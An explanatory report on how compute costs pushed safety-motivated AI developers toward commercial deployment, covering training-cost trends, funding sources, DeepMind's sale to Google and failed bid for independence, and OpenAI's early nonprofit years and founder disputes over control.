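# Why safety-motivated AI developers turned to commercial deployment to pay for compute

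## What it costs to train a frontier model, and who can pay

The founders of the AI companies DeepMind (London, 2010), OpenAI (San Francisco, 2015) and Anthropic (San Francisco, 2021) all said that very capable AI could be dangerous and that they wanted its arrival to go safely. This report uses "safety-motivated developer" for an organisation founded with that stated aim, without judging the aim. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014. OpenAI began as a charity and Anthropic as a company without a product, but both later turned to commercial deployment, which means selling access to a model through an app or a programming interface.

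A recurring explanation for the turn to commercial deployment is that compute, the computing work needed to train or run a model, costs too much. Whether this explanation holds depends on how much compute cost, how fast that cost grew, and who else might have paid it.

### What the money buys

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its data well or completes the tasks that its developers set. The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors or the processors that Google designs for itself. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take tens of thousands of these chips running for months. The chips also need servers to house them, a fast network linking those servers, and a building with enough power and cooling.

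*The finances of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. One gigawatt is roughly the power demand of a million American homes. A separate Epoch AI estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Spread over the life of the equipment, the one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. This annual figure depends heavily on how quickly the chips go out of date. Epoch AI estimates about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

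Hardware accounts for far more of the cost of training a frontier model than electricity does. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that, on average, chips made up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of training runs, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between them 17% and energy 9%. They also estimated staff costs for four well-known models and found that researchers and engineers accounted for between 29% and 49% of the cost of developing each one. Much of their pay came as shares in their employer, and without those shares the staff portion fell to a third at most. A charity has no shares to offer, so it must make up the difference in cash or persuade people to work for less.

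The same study estimates that buying the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have cost about $800 million, while the training run itself cost about $40 million. The second figure is much lower because the chips can be used for other work after the run. Cottier and colleagues therefore counted only the value the chips lost during the run, assuming that a chip loses a little over a quarter of its value each year. A developer can avoid the $800 million purchase by renting, but cost estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high on average as those based on the chips' lost value. If the developer doesn't buy the chips, a cloud company usually does, and it will want something in return for the risk.

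### Three bills

The phrase "cost of a model" has at least three meanings, and arguments about whether a charity could have afforded frontier AI often switch between them.

The final training run is the single long computation that produces a finished model. It costs roughly the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chip, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for about 102 days. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $490 million. The estimate of the hours relies on xAI's rather vague public statements, so the actual cost could be quite different.

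Research compute costs much more than final training runs alone, because it also covers experiments and failed runs. For years outsiders could only guess at its size, but in January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to publish their spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company had released, and includes an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on work such as small-scale trials, producing artificial training data and developing models that were never released.

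The full cost of research was between four and ten times the cost of the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had used a much lower multiple, between 1.2 and 4, but they were estimating the computing behind a single model, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research in a year. The wider count seems right for an organisation that has to keep operating between models, though the sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide.

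Developers that start later may spend less, because they can learn from others which ideas work and skip many of the failed experiments. They should then be able to put a larger share of their money into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu leave the question open.

Inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests from customers or the developer's own staff. If nothing else changes, a model with ten times the traffic needs roughly ten times the chips. Inference for customers is the only one of these expenses that brings in money directly. A developer with no customers would still have to pay for some inference, since its researchers can't study a model without running it.

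### How fast the bill grew

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) was one of the first careful measurements of the compute used to train AI systems. It estimated the compute behind well-known results since 2012 by counting operations where the published details allowed it, and otherwise from the number of chips and the days they ran. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold in under six years. Training costs were still modest. OpenAI believed that the hardware behind the largest runs of the day had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that each run's share of that cost was much lower.

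OpenAI, then a charity with no product, also noted in the analysis that most AI computing in 2018 was already inference, so companies with products could switch their existing chips to training or afford to buy more. It wrote that the trend could last for several more years "if sufficient economic incentive exists".

Cottier and colleagues later measured training in dollars instead of operations. Across 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out, they found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (plausible range 2.0 to 2.9). Epoch AI has since extended the list. The selection below starts with two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Zero for the board game Go and OpenAI Five for the video game Dota 2. The others are general-purpose language models.

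| Model | Developer | Published | Estimated cost of final training run (2023 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | October 2017 | $600,000 |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI | December 2019 | $4 million |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | $2 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | $40 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | $500 million |

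Anthropic's Claude models do not appear in the list, likely because of secrecy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, how much data they were trained on or how long the training took.

If training costs grow 2.4 times a year, they rise about 80-fold in five years, so the successor to a $2 million run today would cost $160 million. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026), is higher, at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, costs rise about 525-fold in five years, and the successor would cost just over $1 billion.

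The two rates probably differ because they cover different models and years. The lower one starts in 2016 and includes every kind of AI, as well as Google's training runs on its own cheap chips. Excluding those runs, Cottier and colleagues found growth of about 3 times a year. The higher rate appears alongside figures for language models since 2020, whose training compute has grown 5 times a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, and dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, close to Epoch's rate. As a rough check, the costs in the table rose 250-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, a little over five years, which falls between the two projections.

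At the current rate, a donor who doubled a gift would keep up with the frontier for less than seven months.

Some people in the industry expected even faster growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that current models cost around $100 million to train and that those already in training cost closer to $1 billion. The Decoder reported that he thought the figure could soon reach $10 billion. More than a year later, Grok 4 cost about $500 million, which suggests that his forecast was too early for final training runs, unless he was including other costs.

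The table above excludes developers' total compute spending because it includes inference, much of which serves paying customers. Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's collection, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

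These are the costs of training frontier models, and good models can cost far less. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which is nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4 and gets comparable results on several tests. A safety-motivated developer content to stay some way behind the frontier would have needed less money, and much of the later argument is about whether that would have been enough.

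### Who can pay, and what they want for it

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, while universities produced one on their own. This pattern is recent and may not last, but it shows that corporate funding has kept up with the cost of training and university funding has not.

Donors ask for less than other funders do. They get no financial return, and they want progress on the cause and sometimes a say in how the organisation pursues it. But donations don't necessarily grow as training costs rise. A foundation's wealth might increase by a tenth in a good year, and donors can lose interest or fall out with the people they fund.

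Governments could afford much more. Cottier and colleagues name governments and a handful of large companies as the only institutions with the resources to work at this scale. Governments would want security, national advantage or public services in exchange for funding, and probably some control over who gets to use the model. In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI urged policymakers to spend more on academic AI research because some of it was becoming too expensive for universities.

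A rich parent company can supply a laboratory with chips it already owns, but it wants control and the use of the technology in its own products. This arrangement can provide a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, in the same range as OpenAI and probably well ahead of Anthropic. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other AI products. A laboratory inside such a company has to compete with these other uses for its share.

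Investors provide money in exchange for a share of future profits, while lenders charge interest and usually require collateral. Both can provide more money than any donor could, although Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest developers now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, which far exceeds their profits and may exceed what they can raise. Because investors expect profits, their money can delay a developer's need to sell something, sometimes for years, but it rarely removes that need.

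Customers pay for a model that is useful to them now and don't ask for a seat on the board, but they leave if a rival's model is better or cheaper. This gives the developer a strong reason to release new models quickly.

A charity can take money from most of these sources, but it cannot sell shares. A share gives its holder part ownership of an organisation, with a right to part of the profits and part of whatever remains if the organisation closes. A charity has no owners, and American law requires it to use its surplus for its charitable purpose and forbids it to pass profits to private individuals. It can borrow and charge for services. It can also own a company that sells shares, as OpenAI chose to do in 2019.

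Another option is to start as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that writes a public purpose into its charter and is legally required to balance that purpose with its shareholders' interests. Anthropic took this form. A public benefit corporation can sell shares like any other company, and its directors have legal protection if they give up some profit for the stated purpose. But the duty is loose, and in Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

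### Training without selling

All of this assumes that a developer wants customers, or at least tolerates them. The alternative is research-only training, in which a developer trains models to study them and doesn't sell access. Such a developer would still pay for final training runs, experiments, and enough inference for its staff to examine the results.

The best-known safety argument for working this way is called microscope AI. It was proposed by Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks and later co-founded Anthropic. Developers would train a model to predict a large body of data, and the model would learn regularities that no human had noticed. They would then examine its internals to work out what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves. The model would never give advice or act in the world, so a model with bad goals would have far fewer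 ways to do harm. The approach depends on whether people can understand a network well enough to extract knowledge they did not already have, and whether human experts using that knowledge could keep pace with rivals who let their models act.

Microscope AI does little to reduce the cost of training, because the model it studies has to be capable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 and $5 billion on research compute. If OpenAI had served no customers but kept the same research programme, it would have avoided most of the inference spending but still spent the $5 billion on research compute.

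## DeepMind's sale to Google and its failed attempt to become independent, 2010 to 2023

DeepMind was the first safety-motivated developer to seek long-term funding, and it did so by selling itself to Google in 2014, five years before OpenAI began selling shares. Its leaders then spent years trying and failing to gain more independence from Google, and the laboratory now builds Google's main AI models.

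### A sale that DeepMind did not have to make

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, mainly for the chance of a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel became DeepMind's first large investor, contributing £1.4 million of the £2 million it raised. Other early investors included Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*.

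Thiel was an odd backer for a company that worried about safety. In 2009 he had said his biggest fear was that very advanced AI would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson puts the price at $600 million. Lanxon (2019) puts it slightly higher, at £400 million, in *Alphabet's DeepMind takes on billion dollar debt and loses $572 million*. Thiel and the other early investors made a return of 5,000%.

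According to Hodson, DeepMind had plenty of cash when Hassabis sold it, and he had sketched out a business in which the company would design games to pay for its research. Google could offer far more cash and computing power, and it agreed that DeepMind would operate as a separate entity. Hassabis insisted on staying in London. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was also sympathetic. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page had said early on that he built Google to found an AI company.

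Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis credits him with more foresight. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) summarises the book as saying that Hassabis already knew when he sold DeepMind that the AI race would go to whoever could afford to stay in it. That may be true, but it is easy to believe afterwards that one saw this coming. Training runs were still cheap in 2018, so in 2014 DeepMind could have expected a gap in compute funding but had not yet run into one.

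### The ethics board

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the sale. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drawn up. It placed DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever created any, under the control of an Ethics Board. The deal also prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Another source said all three founders sat on the board.

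If this account is right, Google bought DeepMind without getting final control over AGI, the technology DeepMind was founded to build, which would be an unusually strong concession. But the account depends on anonymous sources, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. The names of the board's members never became public. The contract also seems to have covered only AGI, which did not exist, and to have given Google ordinary ownership of everything DeepMind made in the meantime.

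DeepMind's health division showed how much that exception mattered. Suleyman set it up in February 2016 to build Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Hospitals would pay a fee based on how well Streams performed, and by the end of 2017 four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service had signed agreements. Because the work needed patient records, Suleyman appointed an independent panel to review it.

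In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that DeepMind's health team would join it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind told Hodson that no contract had yet moved to Google and none would without the hospital's consent. Mike Bracken, a member of the review panel, had resigned in December 2017, reportedly because he thought it was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, though the panel's head disagreed.

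Hodson treats the episode as a warning about DeepMind's independence. It was also a financial setback, because hospitals were customers outside Google and DeepMind had few other prospects for income that Google did not control.

### The attempt to leave

The talks about independence became public in May 2021, when Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that they had failed. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) and Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) both describe her report.

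DeepMind's leaders had proposed several options. One was a partial spin-out, in which the parent company generally keeps some of the shares and gives up the rest. A more radical option was to give DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, which in Britain is often a company limited by guarantee, with members instead of shareholders. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. A nonprofit structure would have addressed this worry by changing DeepMind's ownership, whereas the Ethics Board had been meant to address it by contract while Google owned the company.

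To become independent, DeepMind would have needed funding from outside Google, or continued funding from Google after Google no longer owned it. According to Axios's account of Mallaby's biography, DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards spinning the company out, and lawyers and bankers worked for three years to get Google to agree.

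Hoffman's pledge of $1 billion would have covered about one year of DeepMind's spending at its 2019 level. DeepMind's revenue and loss for that year add up to about £742 million (around $1 billion), which is a rough measure of what it spent. If Google had kept buying DeepMind's services at the same rate, the pledge would have covered the remaining loss for about eighteen months. After that, an independent DeepMind would have needed more donors, investors or customers, as OpenAI did during the same years.

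Google rejected the nonprofit structure, arguing that it made no sense after the company had put so much money into DeepMind. This reasoning is hard to fault commercially, and it meant that each year of Google's support, which DeepMind needed, weakened the case for letting DeepMind become independent.

DeepMind had some power in the negotiation. Many of its researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have them in a semi-detached laboratory than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also benefited from the publicity around AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 before an audience of 280 million. But Google owned all the shares, and the founders were still waiting for part of their payment from the sale. A source told Hodson that Alphabet, the holding company created above Google in 2015, had delayed those payments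 by two years.

In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. The Advanced Technology Review Council, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's work. The fate of the Ethics Board is unclear. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

The founders had wanted outsiders to share control of AGI, but they ended up with a review body made up largely of managers from DeepMind's parent company. It is unclear whether Google broke a promise, because the agreement has never been public. Ownership was the only safeguard that might have still worked if Google changed its mind, and DeepMind gave that up in the 2014 sale.

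### What the accounts show

DeepMind's main British company must publish accounts. The figures below for 2017 come from Hodson, those for 2018 and 2019 from Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, and those for 2020 from ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. The rest come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

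| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) | Support from, or payment to, the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −282 | |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 | Written assurance of funding for another year |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 | Google waives a £1.1 billion loan |
| 2020 | More than triple 2019's | 44 | |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 102 | |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 | Written assurance of funding for another year |
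| 2023 | 1,527 | 113 | Assurance renewed; DeepMind pays a £175 million dividend |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 174 | Assurance renewed |

Google's Irish unit had made the loan, and it waived both the repayments and the interest to help cover DeepMind's losses. Later accounts list a capital contribution of £1,115 million from the parent, which is almost certainly the same money and is more than Hoffman had pledged in total.

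The profits in the table from 2020 onward reflect how DeepMind charges its sister companies, not an ability to support itself. DeepMind sells only to other companies in the Alphabet group. According to its 2024 accounts, it carries out research for them under contract and includes a margin in its fees. Tax rules generally require related companies to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, and adding a margin to costs is a common way to do this. If the research costs £100 million and the margin is 10%, DeepMind bills £110 million and reports a pre-tax profit of £10 million, whether or not anyone outside Google ever pays for the results.

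The figures fit this pattern. In 2022 DeepMind's costs fell by £244 million and its revenue by £284 million. In 2023 costs rose by £381 million and revenue by £446 million. In 2024 both fell again, with revenue falling because DeepMind had less cost to pass on. Its profit still rose that year because the gap between fees and costs widened from about 10% of costs to 19%.

DeepMind's profits over the five profitable years from 2020 to 2024 also totalled only about £494 million, compared with losses of £1.23 billion in the previous three years. When the directors approved the 2024 accounts, they still relied on a letter from Google promising support for at least twelve months. Such letters are routine for subsidiaries, so this one is probably weak evidence of any danger of closure. But it means DeepMind has never had a written funding commitment lasting much more than a year.

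These accounts also leave out most of the compute. At the end of 2024 the company owned £176,000 of equipment and furniture. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, enough to run a one-gigawatt data centre for about 7.4 hours. Epoch AI's estimate of a million or more top-end chips for Google DeepMind must therefore refer to hardware held elsewhere in Alphabet. DeepMind may pay for some of it through internal charges, but the charges its auditor describes checking are for payroll and administration.

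DeepMind's accounts show that it spent £200 million on staff in 2017 and £473 million in 2019, around 60% of its total costs in each year. Before large language models, salaries therefore seem to have been a bigger reason than chips for DeepMind to need Google, at least judging by the costs the company itself had to report. The compute explanation fits DeepMind's later history better than it fits the original sale.

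### From research laboratory to Gemini

For several years Google's money did give DeepMind considerable freedom in its research. DeepMind lost more than a billion pounds while it worked on board games, the video game StarCraft 2 and predicting the shapes of proteins. The protein work, AlphaFold, later won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel prize. Investors or customers would probably not have funded DeepMind's research for so long on the same terms.

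DeepMind faced commercial pressure even then, though it came from inside the company. News reports repeatedly described Google pushing DeepMind to make money from its research, and DeepMind produced software to extend the battery life of Android phones and to cool Google's data centres. In 2016 it said its software had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Some insiders told Hodson that such boasts were exaggerated, and one Google employee thought DeepMind wanted the publicity to claim it was adding value. Researchers also wondered privately whether Ruth Porat, Alphabet's cost-cutting finance chief, would target DeepMind next.

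The pressure became much greater after OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, went viral in December 2022. Around that time, Hassabis was still advising against moving fast and breaking things, in Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its AI work, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group, Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race.

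The merger changed researchers' daily work. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Mallaby said Hassabis brought in "strike teams", a method DeepMind had borrowed from video-game development, and moved researchers onto shared code with a defined result to deliver. The main result was Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, which outranked OpenAI's on benchmarks within two and a half years.

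Hassabis has said that Google's wealth still protects the laboratory. Asked at Davos in 2026 whether he felt pushed to make money through advertising, he told Axios that he felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI was testing advertisements at the time and expected to lose $14 billion that year. Having a rich parent does spare Google DeepMind some commercial pressure, because it doesn't have to raise money from investors or prepare to list its shares, and it can wait longer for a product to become profitable.

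But even a laboratory that does not need to earn money may have to win customers. Google's existing business depends on people using its products, so a better chatbot from a rival threatens the company that funds DeepMind. Once that threat appeared, Google had good reason to assign its best AI researchers to respond, and after 2021 DeepMind had no separate ownership that would have let it refuse. Google, which competes with OpenAI for users, now decides when to release a model and how much of the laboratory's effort to spend on it. Hassabis might well have wanted to compete anyway. Mallaby reports that critics usually call him too consumed with winning.

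In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, would run the laboratory and report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission was still to build AI responsibly and that his main task was to deliver the "ambitious Gemini roadmap". Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, several leading researchers had left for competitors, and some people at the company blamed low morale for part of the delay.

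Engineers who spoke to Fortune for *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) feared the change would end the long-standing firewall between DeepMind and Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying London remained central and DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left in the same reshuffle to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Google is an investor in the company and its cloud provider. Dean told the New York Times that Discovery Loop might make decisions that were not purely in its own financial interest, and that leaving a publicly traded company gave him more room to make them.

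## OpenAI as a charity: donations, compute and the search for billions, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to DeepMind's sale. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world. That December he and Musk announced OpenAI with the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others.

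Many of the founders' messages from the next three years are public because Musk later sued. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation posted on the forum LessWrong, arranges the court exhibits and OpenAI's own releases by date. The record is incomplete because the two sides chose much of what was released and the founders settled some things by phone or in person.

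### A billion dollars pledged, about $135 million received

Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. When Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement in November 2015, Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He told them to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide.

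The nonprofit has received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024). That is roughly $135 million in just over eight years, or less than 14% of the pledge. News reports on the lawsuit put Musk's contribution at $38 million (Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026) or at $40 million plus four Tesla cars (The Republic).

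OpenAI had received even less by late 2017. In notes from that November, Brockman recorded Musk complaining that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash, and that people listed as backers on the website had given nothing. If the 70% was right and Musk never gave more than $45 million, donors had contributed at most about $64 million in total by then.

The missing money mattered in the short run. According to the same notes, OpenAI could use at most $150 million in 2018, and at that rate the full billion would have lasted more than six years. But by then the founders were already talking about $10 billion.

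### From salaries to chips

In OpenAI's first year, its founders worried more about pay than about computers. Altman heard in December 2015 that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. In February 2016, Brockman was offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. One researcher he wanted was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google. Sutskever wrote that month that AI was missing key ideas, that top people produced them, and that massive computer clusters played "a less important role".

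OpenAI could still get compute cheaply. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of cloud computing for $10 million over three years if it would test Microsoft's software and promote it to other researchers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Within days Microsoft dropped the promotional duties and agreed that either side could leave at any time. Microsoft apparently considered good publicity and a well-known customer worth a discount of about $50 million, but a company would presumably want much more in return for billions.

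Sutskever had changed his mind about clusters by June 2017, when OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, starting with a simpler one-against-one version. He explained in an email that extra machines had once let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time but not finish a large one sooner, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to split a single experiment across hundreds of chips, which let them run one 100 times bigger in about the same time. The smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger, and Sutskever wanted ten times as many graphics processors within two months.

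In his July email, he wrote that OpenAI had 600 processors and needed 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He guessed that Google Brain had about 100,000. The hardware budget would have to grow exponentially each year, but he thought less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI.

On 11 August 2017 the program beat the world's best players one-on-one. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

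The table lists the estimates in chronological order. Most come from the emails. The figures for November 2017 and mid-January 2018 are from OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which prints long extracts from Brockman's private journal.

| Date | Who | What they thought OpenAI needed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Brockman and Altman | $100 million |
| November 2015 | Musk | $1 billion, as a public commitment |
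| July 2017 | Sutskever | Up to $18 million for processors over the next year; under $10 billion of hardware in total |
| August 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever | $200 million to $1 billion in a first round from investors |
| November 2017 | Brockman | At most $150 million for 2018; $10 billion eventually |
| January 2018 | The founders | $10 billion, through a sale of digital tokens |
| December 2018 | Musk, after leaving | "billions per year immediately or forget it" |

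According to OpenAI's 2024 account, the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. But the emails from 2017 give a total of under $10 billion, and an annual figure in the billions first appears in Musk's message of December 2018. The lower estimate hardly helps the case for staying a charity, since $10 billion was about 74 times what donors ever gave. It was also far too low, as OpenAI plans to spend about five times that amount on compute in 2026 alone.

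But these were forecasts, and OpenAI's founders looked for investors because they expected to run short of money later. Brockman wrote in November 2017 that more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster" at that moment, and in December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even with aggressive growth. Altman may already have been counting on investors, who joined in March 2019. Still, the emails don't show OpenAI giving up an important experiment in these years for lack of money.

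The forecast also depended on OpenAI's goal of building safe AGI, since an organisation that only wanted to study AI could have accepted a smaller cluster. Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed to reach that goal began with having the best AI results every year and included "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

### Who would control the company

By July 2017 the founders had begun to agree that a charity was the wrong structure. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. They were also discussing a merger with Cerebras, a startup designing AI chips. A week later Brockman sketched a path in which OpenAI would become a for-profit making its own hardware in 2018 and, later, a government project.

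The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, though he expected his board votes to shrink to about a quarter as investors joined. He had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation for the purpose, according to OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that these terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They had founded OpenAI partly because they feared that Demis Hassabis could gain such control at DeepMind, and they didn't want to give it to Musk instead. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

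Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. Reid Hoffman, who also backed DeepMind's attempt to leave Google, stepped in to cover OpenAI's salaries and running costs. OpenAI's one real cash emergency in the record came from depending on a single donor and had little to do with the cost of compute.

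For a few weeks the founders returned to the idea of a charity. Shivon Zilis, Musk's link to OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also thought Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI a grant earlier that year, might give much more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything. That sum would have covered two-thirds of the most OpenAI could use in 2018, and 1% of the $10 billion.

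### Tesla, tokens and Musk's departure

Musk next proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, his car company. By OpenAI's account, he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then rise exponentially. The offer resembled DeepMind's deal with Google, and OpenAI turned it down. Its staff did not want to work at Tesla. When discussing Cerebras, Brockman and Sutskever had already pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not fit OpenAI's mission.

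In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Zilis later described the idea as a way for buyers to purchase compute in advance. OpenAI's safety team worried about unintended effects. Musk had first agreed to the plan, according to OpenAI, but he withdrew his support at the end of the month. He wrote that the offering would destroy OpenAI's credibility and that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

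Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, laid out the options for Musk. He said that DeepMind's operating expenses had been around $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete. Becoming a for-profit would probably attract a lot of investment, but building a product from scratch would "steal focus from AI research", and investors might push the company in the wrong directions. Karpathy preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow" and pay for research by selling self-driving vehicles. That plan would also have made OpenAI dependent on commercial success, but through Tesla's vehicles and with Musk in charge.

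Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever, saying Karpathy was exactly right. Musk left the board on 20 February 2018 and said he would pursue AGI at Tesla. By late March, Altman was working on a way for four or five large companies to invest in return for a capped profit. This idea led to the company that OpenAI announced a year later.

In April OpenAI prepared its Charter, a short statement of principles that it still cites. The draft Altman sent to Musk says OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity, and adds, "We anticipate needing to marshal substantial resources to fulfill our mission". It promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could hinder broad benefit. It does not specify whether the resources would come from donors, investors or customers, which allowed for the plan Altman was already working on.

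Another passage of the draft says OpenAI needed such large resources because it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Anyone who accepts this has to keep paying as the frontier gets more expensive. The draft makes one exception. If a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to stop competing with it and start helping it. Musk replied that the draft sounded fine.

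### Compute, control and money

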